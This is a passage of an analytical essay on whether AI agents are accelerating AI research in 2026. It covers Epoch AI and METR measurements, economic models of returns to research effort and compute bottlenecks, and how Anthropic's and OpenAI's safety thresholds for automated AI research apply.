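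Several measures show the acceleration of 2024. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI tried to predict four measures of capability with eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the models released before a certain date and checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. This is a harder test than matching past scores, which a flexible curve can do even if it predicts future scores badly.

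On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Some curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well, so the study doesn't rule out growing feedback. But the change began in 2024, when agents could do little AI research.

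The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not used reinforcement learning to train models for such conditions. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it may have missed a change. If AI were speeding up research in general, we would expect WeirdML scores to benefit at least somewhat. A gain mainly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, looks more like the result of reinforcement learning.

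The study was done too early to show much about the agents of 2026, and a few months of newer scores are easy to misread. The best ECI score in Epoch AI's table rose by about 3 points from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 Pro that October, then by about 8 points over the next five months, to GPT-5.4 Pro. The pace appears to have tripled, but if GPT-5 Pro's true score were two points higher, which is within its margin of error, the increase in pace would be only about 40%.

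### Different companies, different dates

| Measure | Developer | When progress sped up | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Best of all developers, mostly OpenAI | April 2024 | 1.9 times |
| METR time horizon | Best of all developers | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| ECI | Anthropic | Late 2025 | About 2 times |
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI | February 2026 | 4 to 10 times |
| Pretraining loss | Anthropic | 2026 | Probably faster, but unclear |

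OpenAI's loss has a sharp break that its capability scores lack, while Anthropic's capability scores have a clear break and its loss has at most a mild one. This doesn't fit the idea that coding agents caused all of these changes, because then both companies' loss and capability scores should have started improving faster around the time agents became good at research. Reinforcement learning could explain both companies' gains on the ECI, as nostalgebraist suggests. The sudden fall in loss seems mostly specific to OpenAI.

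Only these two companies have published enough to compare. Mowshowitz has called on Google to release its losses too. They would be especially useful because Google DeepMind's Kavukcuoglu credits AI with speeding up work on Gemini.

None of the public series shows whether people or AI came up with an improvement. A fall in loss can't come directly from reinforcement learning, but it could come from more chips or from a good idea by a company's researchers or its agents. The ECI combines the effects of pretraining, reinforcement learning and any tuning for benchmarks. METR therefore needed interviews and internal records to judge AI's share at Anthropic, and the redaction of most of that evidence matters a lot because the public series can't replace it.

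Agents may be contributing to AI research even though there was no general acceleration in 2026. If Cotra is right that keeping up the pace takes more and more research, agents could be supplying much of the extra work at OpenAI while its capability scores rise at the old rate.

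## Does faster AI research feed on itself?

If METR is right, AI has roughly doubled the pace at which Anthropic's models improve. That could be a one-time gain, like the one accountants got from the first spreadsheet programs, which sped up their work but did not produce better spreadsheet programs. The explosion reading requires better models to speed up research so much that each improvement takes less time than the last, even if nobody adds staff or chips.

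*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a feedback loop from "self-sustaining acceleration". A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output today becomes its input tomorrow, which is arguably true of most technologies and has long been true of AI. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI can keep progress speeding up with no growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so the company clearly has a feedback loop. Whether it could keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs depends on how strong the loop is.

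### How strong the loop has to be

Software progress means gains from better methods with computing power held fixed. It depends on research labour and computing power for experiments, and it gets harder over time because researchers find the easy ideas first.

It is simplest to leave compute out to begin with, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, do in their main calculation. They use a standard formula from the economics of innovation, which amounts to

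growth rate of software = c × E^λ / A^β

Here A is software quality, E is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Suppose people do all the research, and a company makes its researchers ten times faster. Progress speeds up at first, but growth slows again as A rises while E stays constant. If β is 1, each doubling of software takes twice as long as the one before.

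Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that runs twice as efficiently lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E gives

growth rate of software ∝ A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Economists usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the "returns to research effort".

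Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the condition with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but the difficulty grows faster than the workforce only in the first.

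If λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Eth and Davidson worked through one example with r above 1 and one with r below 1, both with a first doubling that takes a month.

| Doubling of software | Days needed if r = 0.7 | Days needed if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 41 | 19 |
| Third | 55 | 12 |
| Fourth | 74 | 7.6 |
| Fifth | 100 | 4.8 |
| All five | 300 | 73 |

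With r at 3, all the later doublings together would take about eight more days, after which the formula gives infinite progress. That can't happen, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, and r would have to fall below 1 as software approached it. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think the limit lies just above human ability, but nobody knows where it is.

In the r = 0.7 column, the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, yet software still improves 32-fold in ten months. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly as fast as the best AI systems were improving in 2025 from better software and more hardware combined. So fast progress for a year after full automation would not show that the feedback was self-sustaining.

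Much of that speed would come from a single jump at the start. Eth and Davidson put the doubling time of software in 2025 at about six months and guessed that full automation might cut it to a month or two, because there would suddenly be many more researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. AI uses around 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day, so the chips could do the work of some 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. That figure assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

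### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates research, because r also describes research done by people. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of total research to date. If total research doubles every eighteen months and software doubles every nine, r is 2.

Forethought relies most on an Epoch AI study of computer vision, which put r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of program run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson then allowed for gains that these figures leave out, such as better fine-tuning and entirely new abilities. They thought each of the two allowances might double r, and their best guess for r was 1 to 4. The allowances are guesses, and without them the computer vision estimate leaves a substantial chance that the acceleration would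 fizzle out.

Chan and colleagues use newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. In two of the three, the 90% interval extends below 1. On average λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how fast training efficiency has been doubling, nine doublings take 17 months. Progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as now, and a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks. (Eth and Davidson are also among the authors of this paper, so it is not an entirely independent check on their earlier one.)

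Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the true value of r might differ. Experiment compute and training compute grew rapidly over the same years as the number of researchers, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from added compute. The transformer, for example, improves performance much more in large training runs than in small ones. If compute stopped growing, r would be lower than the historical figures suggest.

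Other errors could push the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates cover only pretraining and miss later improvements. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace a brilliant one. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting authors on published papers, which could bias the result either way. And economists have tested these formulas on industries where productivity grows by a few percent a year, so nobody knows if they still hold when software doubles every month.

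### While people still do some of the work

Amdahl's law implies that tasks only people can do limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI does 80% of the work instantly and the rest goes no faster, research becomes at most 5 times as fast. At 95%, the limit is 20 times. Forethought points out that researchers who have handed over 95% of their tasks can spend all their time on the remaining 5%, so those tasks get 20 times as much human effort as before.

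The feedback can continue only if better AI also takes over tasks that previously needed people. If AI's share of the tasks stopped growing, the ceiling would stop rising, however good AI became at the tasks it already did. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore models an improvement in AI as both increasing the research that AI can do with a given amount of computing power and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do.

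Once AI's tasks take almost no time, the speed of research depends only on the share of tasks left to humans. If every doubling of software halved that share, the ceiling on the speedup would rise from 5 to 10 to 20 to 40, and research would speed up as if the workforce had doubled each time. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration would still be r > 1. But if it took four doublings of software to halve the human share, r would have to be greater than 4. Chan and colleagues note that there are no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

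### Cotra's arithmetic

Cotra used METR's result to estimate how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Her calculation assumes that models improve through more training compute and better software. METR found that training compute had not been growing faster, so all the extra speed must come from better software. For total progress to double, software must now improve 3 times as fast if it used to account for half of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to account for two-thirds. Cotra gives a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

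She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally to software progress. In the simplest model of this kind, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, research output is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of compute. Making software improve 2 to 3 times as fast with no extra compute therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. The labour needed changes a lot if compute matters more or less than labour.

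| Labour's weight in research | Labour needed for software to improve 2 times as fast | Labour needed for 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |
| One-half (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 9 times |
| One-third | 8 times | 27 times |
| One-quarter | 16 times | 81 times |

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Anthropic has already had some months of faster progress, and Cotra guesses that labour uplift is now about 10x, though she thinks it could be much higher or lower.

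Cotra means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which speeds up research far more than having ten times as many researchers would. People duplicate work and wait for one another's results, so she doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped Anthropic up as much.

A tenfold uplift is hard to believe. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that AI completed 26% of its R&D work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Even if people spent no time on that 26%, a tenfold uplift would require them to do the remaining 74% more than seven times as fast as before. Agents do help with much of the remaining work, and the share AI completes with only high-level supervision had probably risen by October. But if the true uplift is well below 10 times, either labour has more weight than Cotra assumes or something besides AI caused much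 of the doubling.

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Better models would speed up researchers even more, and the researchers would then produce the next models sooner.

This assumes that METR is right about both the doubling and its cause. It also assumes that further gains in capability will keep adding to labour uplift, and by enough to outweigh scarcer ideas and limited compute. On Cotra's assumptions, making overall progress four times as fast as it used to be would require software to improve 5.5 to 7 times as fast. That would take 30 to 49 times the labour, even if ideas didn't get harder to find. By Amdahl's law, people's share of the original work would have to fall from about a tenth to 2% or 3%. That might happen quickly, since the share of work AI did with little supervision rose so much between March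 and August. But the last few percent probably includes the tasks agents are worst at, such as deciding which research questions are worth asking.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also got superintelligence in about a year, using a simple model of Davidson's. Their result holds only if software improvements alone can keep progress accelerating, so it isn't evidence that they will. METR's figures surprised the team, who belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast scenario *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of so much AI-driven acceleration by November. AI may be advancing much faster than they thought, or METR's estimate may be too high.

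Lifland and colleagues also projected progress at its recent pace, without further acceleration. Even then, by the end of 2027 a company would probably choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. A laboratory could therefore reach full automation on schedule even if the feedback was weak.

### Three links in the loop

Davidson makes the same distinction in his response to METR. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling as strong evidence that full automation is close, but only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. He divides the loop into three links:

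more capable models → more research labour → more total research effort → more capable models

The earlier model can express this with three numbers. Suppose that 1% better software provides a% more labour, that 1% more labour provides b% more research effort when compute is fixed, and that 1% more effort eventually makes software r% better. Progress keeps accelerating if

a × b × r > 1

The simple model assumed that a and b were both 1. Cotra's equal weights make b 0.5, so if a is 1, r must be greater than 2. All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are below 2. The assumption about compute that makes today's labour uplift look large in Cotra's analysis therefore also makes an explosion on a fixed stock of chips less likely. The loop could still sustain itself if a were well above 1.

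Davidson changed his mind most about a, the link between AI capability and the research labour AI provides, which he now considers much stronger than he used to. While Anthropic's models made about two years' worth of progress on the capability index, the research labour they provided grew much more than he would have expected.

This reasoning may be circular, because nobody has measured the labour directly. Cotra inferred a tenfold uplift by assuming a value for b. If b is higher than she assumed, the same doubling required less labour, and a is weaker. The staff polls provide some separate evidence that the uplift is large, but METR itself gave them little weight.

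Compute matters in the link from labour to total effort, and Davidson says he learned only a little about that link. In the first version of his post, published six days earlier, he wrote that the doubling ruled out strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. On those views, faster growth in labour makes little difference unless compute grows faster too. In the later version he says only that the doubling counts against the most extreme view of this kind. Compute might still cap progress at several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test that. The more cautious wording seems right, particularly since Anthropic may have given its researchers more computing power for experiments.

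He also slightly raised his estimate for the last link, from effort to capability. If AI did not cause the acceleration, and hiring and experiment compute did not speed up either, then the same research effort must have started to produce more progress. Doubting that AI provides much labour is therefore a reason to rate this link higher. But if the cause was a late gain from reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suggests, research may have become more productive only temporarily. One very good idea can speed up progress for a year without permanently raising r, the returns to effort.

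Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but leaves either outcome plausible. Even if the feedback dies out, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, and he doubts society could handle that pace.

### Can labour replace compute?

Compute limits research less if labour can easily substitute for it. A laboratory with more researchers but the same number of chips could design its experiments more carefully, choose them better, and learn more from small ones. Sceptics reply that researchers eventually have to test an idea at full scale, however carefully they have thought about it.

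Economists measure how easily labour can replace compute with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Labour can replace compute fairly well if σ is above 1, but each input is of limited use without the other if σ is below 1. The table shows how total research effort changes when labour grows and compute doesn't, if the two start with equal weight.

| How well labour replaces compute | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Most that any amount of labour can achieve |
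|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Fairly well (σ = 1, Cotra's assumption) | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| Very well (σ = 2.58) | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |

The top and bottom rows roughly match the two estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), both from the same data. The paper covers how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their research budgets between people and chips from 2014 to 2024, as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by buying much more computing power per researcher, that suggests computing power and researchers are good substitutes. In the baseline model, the companies did respond this way, and σ was 2.58.

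But the largest models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed more computing power. In their alternative model, Whitfill and Wu counted the near-frontier experiments a company could afford instead of its raw computing power. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and companies did not respond by using more people and fewer experiments. With this model, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

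The choice between these models affects whether an explosion is plausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion depends on r, as in the simple model. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling, and software could keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as it improved. If they did, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Both rest on only 27 observations, one for each company in each year with data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier experiments a company could run therefore never changed in their data, and they acknowledge that the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong as a result. The baseline model has better data, but taking account of the size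 of training runs changed σ hugely, which should not have happened if the baseline model were correct.

In the frontier-experiments model, better algorithms don't remove the bottleneck on experiments, because they make the largest training runs more efficient by the same proportion as the experiments. Researchers still have to test ideas at the scale of the new, more capable models, and the number of such tests they can run stays the same.

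A more promising reply is that AI might learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of the full scale were good enough, a company could run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-scale test. Whitfill and Wu allow for this, but they treat the benefit as fixed. If AI researchers kept getting better at these predictions, the number of useful experiments would grow without any new chips, and the ceiling would rise. Chan and colleagues consider the question unsettled, because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

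Anthropic's doubling is limited evidence about whether an explosion is coming. If AI caused it, σ can't be close to zero, unless experiment compute also grew faster. But suppose σ is 0.5 and compute starts with a weight of a fifth instead of a half. Ten times the labour then produces 3.6 times the research effort, slightly more than on Cotra's assumption, but no amount of labour can produce more than five times the effort. Today, a company facing this limit would look much like one heading for an explosion.

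### Time, chips and the shape of an explosion

Even with plenty of labour and compute, the largest training runs take months, and a laboratory can't learn from a model it hasn't finished training. Forethought suggests that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the runs. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. Laboratories can also improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either method can go.

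Ord (2026) examines these delays in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Feedback loops in AI take anywhere from seconds to decades. As AI replaces people in the slower steps, each round of improvement gets shorter, and growth accelerates. But machine speed limits how short a round can get, so once AI does everything, growth settles at a new and much faster exponential rate. It later slows as software approaches its limits. If Ord is right, progress could accelerate for years during the changeover from human to machine research and then stop accelerating. Anyone who extrapolated from the middle of that period would wrongly predict an explosion.

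All these models unrealistically keep the stock of chips fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a loop in which higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere led to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent it as long as automation advanced fast enough. Much of this loop depends on chip factories and the wider economy, so one company would find the gains harder to keep to itself than a better training method.

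Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research are still too small to set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Better estimates would require companies to disclose how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and the chips that run AI researchers. No such breakdown exists even for 2024, so Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company allocated its computing power the way OpenAI did.

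## What level of automation would count as the trigger?

Nobody can yet measure how strong the feedback is, so a threshold defined by its strength is hard to apply. AI companies have set other thresholds for automated AI research, mainly to decide when they need stronger safeguards. Some depend on how fast AI is improving, and others on what it can do without people. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached one of its thresholds, and Anthropic came so close to one of its own that people disagree about whether the company has crossed it.

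A safety threshold should come early enough to leave time to prepare. The forecasters' trigger is the point after which they expect a decisive lead. A company could therefore cross its own threshold well before the trigger occurs.

### Twice as fast as what?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold for automated AI research that the company can reach in two ways. It reaches the threshold if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times what those employees cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation.

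For the acceleration to count as dramatic, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The pace must also be double the fastest it has observed without such contributions over at least three generations of models. Automation, and not just hiring or extra chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

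Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, the gain would be 9 × 9, or 81 times. If compute only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

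Anthropic clarified its threshold in April 2026 because some readers had taken an earlier wording to mean that researchers would become twice as productive. On that mistaken reading, the company had probably already crossed the threshold, since its research staff estimated in March that AI let them produce about four times as much.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not yet believe it had reached a doubling. Brinsa reports that the company privately thought its estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low.

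Cotra reports that Anthropic had changed its position by early November, writing in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the same week, METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the doubling threshold.

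The evidence is too imprecise to show whether a company is slightly below 2 or slightly above it. METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumptions.

The cause of the acceleration matters less here than for the crossover reading, because the policy requires only that automation plausibly played a large role. METR's guess of 80% easily meets that standard. Even someone who thinks reinforcement learning is the more likely explanation could agree that automation is a plausible one.

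The choice of baseline matters much more. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold was compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. The July version's baseline is the fastest extended period of progress made without much help from AI. This raises the threshold because the best models began to improve nearly twice as fast in 2024. The table compares several possible baselines with Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 index points a year. It treats a point on Anthropic's index as equal to a point on Epoch AI's, which is only roughly true.

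| Baseline | Points a year | Anthropic's recent pace compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Best models from any company before April 2024 | About 9 | 3.3 times |
| Anthropic's models, March 2024 to October 2025 | About 15 | 1.9 times |
| Best models from any company after April 2024 | About 17 | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's models today without help from AI, on METR's central estimates | About 18 | 1.6 times |

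If the pace before April 2024 is used as a rough stand-in for the February baseline, Anthropic would be far past double that pace. Cotra relies on METR's comparison with Anthropic's own earlier models, which puts the company almost exactly at the threshold. But OpenAI's models improved slightly faster than those earlier Anthropic models after 2024, at a time when agents could do little research. If the baseline has to be the fastest progress at any company, Anthropic is probably still short of the threshold.

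The rate Anthropic "would expect" is ambiguous too. It could mean a continuation of the old trend, or the pace Anthropic would manage today with its present staff and chips but no AI. On the second interpretation, progress has to be twice as fast with AI as without it, so AI must account for half of the current pace, which is the crossover, at least if the contributions of people and AI add up. On METR's estimate of AI's role, reaching the crossover would take a pace about 2.7 times the old one.

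### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches one of them, High, if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. OpenAI requires stronger security for models at that level.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. A model qualifies if it is a research agent better than human scientists, or if it causes an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The faster pace, for example four weeks per improvement, has to last for several months. OpenAI must halt further development at this level until it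 has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement. Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with that rating. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) gave the company credit for admitting this. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, fell below that level.

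OpenAI's High level is close to the assistance reading. A researcher with an excellent assistant gets a lot more done but still decides what to do, and the level doesn't require the assistant to contribute more than the researcher. OpenAI describes the level as a sign that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate", which is a much weaker claim than saying a runaway process has begun.

The Critical speed test requires a much larger acceleration than Anthropic's doubling, but its result depends on how one measures a generation of progress. OpenAI's scores on the ECI have risen at a nearly constant rate since 2024, so by that measure the company is far from a fivefold acceleration. But its pretraining loss fell about seven times as fast after February 2026 as in the preceding years, and did so for most of a year, so by that measure OpenAI has already passed the required speed. It may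 still not have met the test, because the model has to cause the improvement, and more chips and a backlog of human research could explain much of the fall in loss.

The online essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* similarly objects that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement, explained how to compare one release with another, or put a number on "several months". It also argues that the threshold is too permissive, and proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body finds that its models have reached a time horizon of two months on METR's measure.

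An outside test with a fixed number would be harder for a company to reinterpret, but it would still be imprecise. ErnestScribbler found that METR's horizon estimates could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, OpenAI might stop almost five months too early or too late. A long horizon also doesn't show that AI research is speeding up, since a model could complete two-month programming projects at a company whose progress was limited by its supply of chips.

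OpenAI may soon replace these definitions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them.

### Working without people

Other milestones measure how much AI can do alone. OpenAI has met its goal of an automated research intern and is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But OpenAI says this system will "work under human supervision", so the company could reach its 2028 goal without satisfying the full-automation reading of the trigger.

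OpenAI and Anthropic both use "recursive self-improvement" mainly for something that hasn't happened yet. OpenAI describes its agents as part of its progress toward recursive self-improvement, and says it does not yet know how to reach a full version safely. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*, Anthropic uses the term for the point where a model designs and builds its successor with little human input. Humans still choose what to improve and decide which results to trust, which is a fair reason to withhold the term today.

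Human supervision can mean different things, though. One laboratory might need people because its agents keep choosing bad experiments. Another might have agents that could work alone but require a person's approval as a safeguard. The full-automation reading depends on what AI can do without people, so only the second laboratory would meet it, even if both had the same number of supervisors. How often supervisors overrule the agents, and whether doing so improves the results, would help distinguish the two.

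Anthropic's replacement test avoids part of this problem because it concerns what models could do, regardless of the work the company gives them. But it covers only research scientists and engineers, so a company could pass it while its executives still decided what kind of model to build. Some people would not accept that as AI improving itself.

The test is also hard to apply. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that by February 2026 Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests. Anthropic therefore judged their capabilities mainly from a survey of 16 employees, in which one changed answer would move the result by about six percentage points.

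The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, links AI's independence to the speed of AI research. Its first milestone is a superhuman coder, an AI that can cheaply do the work of the best programmer at an AI company, and do it faster. The next three are an AI that matches the best human at all AI research, one that is far better than any human researcher, and one that is far better than people at every intellectual task. The forecasters estimated that these four would make algorithmic progress about 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 times as fast as without AI.

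These multipliers exclude gains from additional training compute, so METR's doubling isn't directly comparable. Cotra's conversion, which puts the software acceleration at 2 to 3 times, is more comparable. In *AI 2027*, AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress in January 2027, and the superhuman coder arrives in March. Mowshowitz therefore describes METR's result as several months ahead of the scenario.

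Progress towards independence looks slower. OpenAI's agents still finish only about a third of their day-long tasks without help, far short of a superhuman coder. If Anthropic's agents are about as good and METR's estimate is right, AI can speed up research considerably before it can replace even the programmers. AI could therefore meet a threshold based on speed well before one based on independence.

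### Who drives improvement when people choose and AI does the work?

The crossover is the hardest of the four readings to apply because people and agents do different parts of the same job. Suppose a laboratory's agents run 40 experiments a month and one in five leads to an improvement, so the laboratory makes eight improvements a month. The agents account for nine-tenths of the working hours, but people choose all the experiments.

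People have time for only ten experiments without the agents, and make two improvements. The agents still run 40 experiments without the people, but choose them less well. The table shows the results if the agents' own choices succeed at different rates.

| Success rate of experiments that agents choose | Improvements without people | Progress lost without agents | Progress lost without people | Agents' share of the credit |
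|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | 1 | 75% | 88% | 44% |
| 1 in 20 | 2 | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 75% | 50% | 63% |

The hours are the same in every row, so they can't show who is driving the improvement. The progress lost by removing one side can't be that side's share of the credit either. If agents choose successfully one time in 20, removing either side alone reduces the laboratory's progress by 75%, and the two shares would add up to 150%.

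The last column divides credit using the Shapley value, a standard method from game theory. It averages what each side produces alone and what it adds when it joins the other. In the middle row, agents produce two improvements alone and add six when they join the people, so they get credit for four of the eight. However many hours they work, agents reach half the credit only when they are reasonably good at choosing experiments.

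At OpenAI, agents supplied about 76% of the hours in August. On METR's central estimates, removing AI would slow Anthropic by about 40%. Nobody has estimated how much removing people would slow it. But agents have done so badly at open-ended research on their own that the slowdown would probably be well over 40%, so by this measure people still contribute more than AI.

The Shapley value is only a convention, and Bostrom didn't use it. He cared about the crossover because beyond it each improvement in the AI adds substantially to the effort behind the next one. A more direct test is how much faster progress would become if the agents improved and everything else stayed the same.

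If the agents in the example became fast enough to run 80 experiments a month, and people could choose all 80 as well as before, improvements would double from eight to 16 a month. But people might have time to choose only 40. If the agents chose the other 40 and one in 20 succeeded, the total would rise from eight to ten. Twice as many experiments would then produce only 25% more improvements, because people wouldn't have time to choose them all.

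Human review has already become a bottleneck of this kind at Anthropic. Better agents may also take over some of the choosing and reviewing, which would ease the bottleneck. A laboratory could learn a lot by recording how much its progress sped up after each new model reached its researchers, but it would have to account for new staff and chips that arrived at the same time.

### The four readings against the record

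| Reading | Met by early December 2026? | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Met | Agents write most of the code at Anthropic and run many experiments at the leading laboratories, and OpenAI rates a released model High for self-improvement |
| Crossover | Unknown, probably not yet | On METR's central estimates, AI accounts for about 40% of Anthropic's pace, but its range allows for more than half |
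| Full automation | Not met | People still set research priorities and help agents with most day-long tasks, and agents working alone do badly on projects that need a new idea |
| Explosion | Unknown, probably not | Estimates of the returns to research effort fall on both sides of the level required, and no public measure shows progress repeatedly speeding up without more staff or chips |

Even large errors in the evidence would not change the verdicts on assistance and full automation. Agents would still be doing a substantial part of Anthropic's research work even if AI had caused none of the company's acceleration. They would still need people for much of that work even if METR had underestimated the acceleration.

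The conclusion about crossover is much less certain. If a late gain from reinforcement learning caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, AI could account for 20% or less of the current pace. Google has published too little for a similar estimate, and METR's investigation of Anthropic ended in October.

The verdict on whether an explosion has begun is uncertain for a different reason. A feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself might look unremarkable in its first year, when only one or two generations of models had passed through it. The best available reason to think such a loop hasn't started is Chan and colleagues' judgement that AI is close to that point but hasn't reached it.

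### Can defenders of the forecast always raise the threshold?

A sceptic could object that, with these distinctions, no evidence could ever count against the forecast. AI now writes most of the code at a leading laboratory, and defenders of the forecast can reply that writing code was never enough. If AI did most of the research, they could require it to do all of it, and after that they could require an explosion. The objection is reasonable, because people have often decided that a task didn't require intelligence soon after a computer learned to do it.

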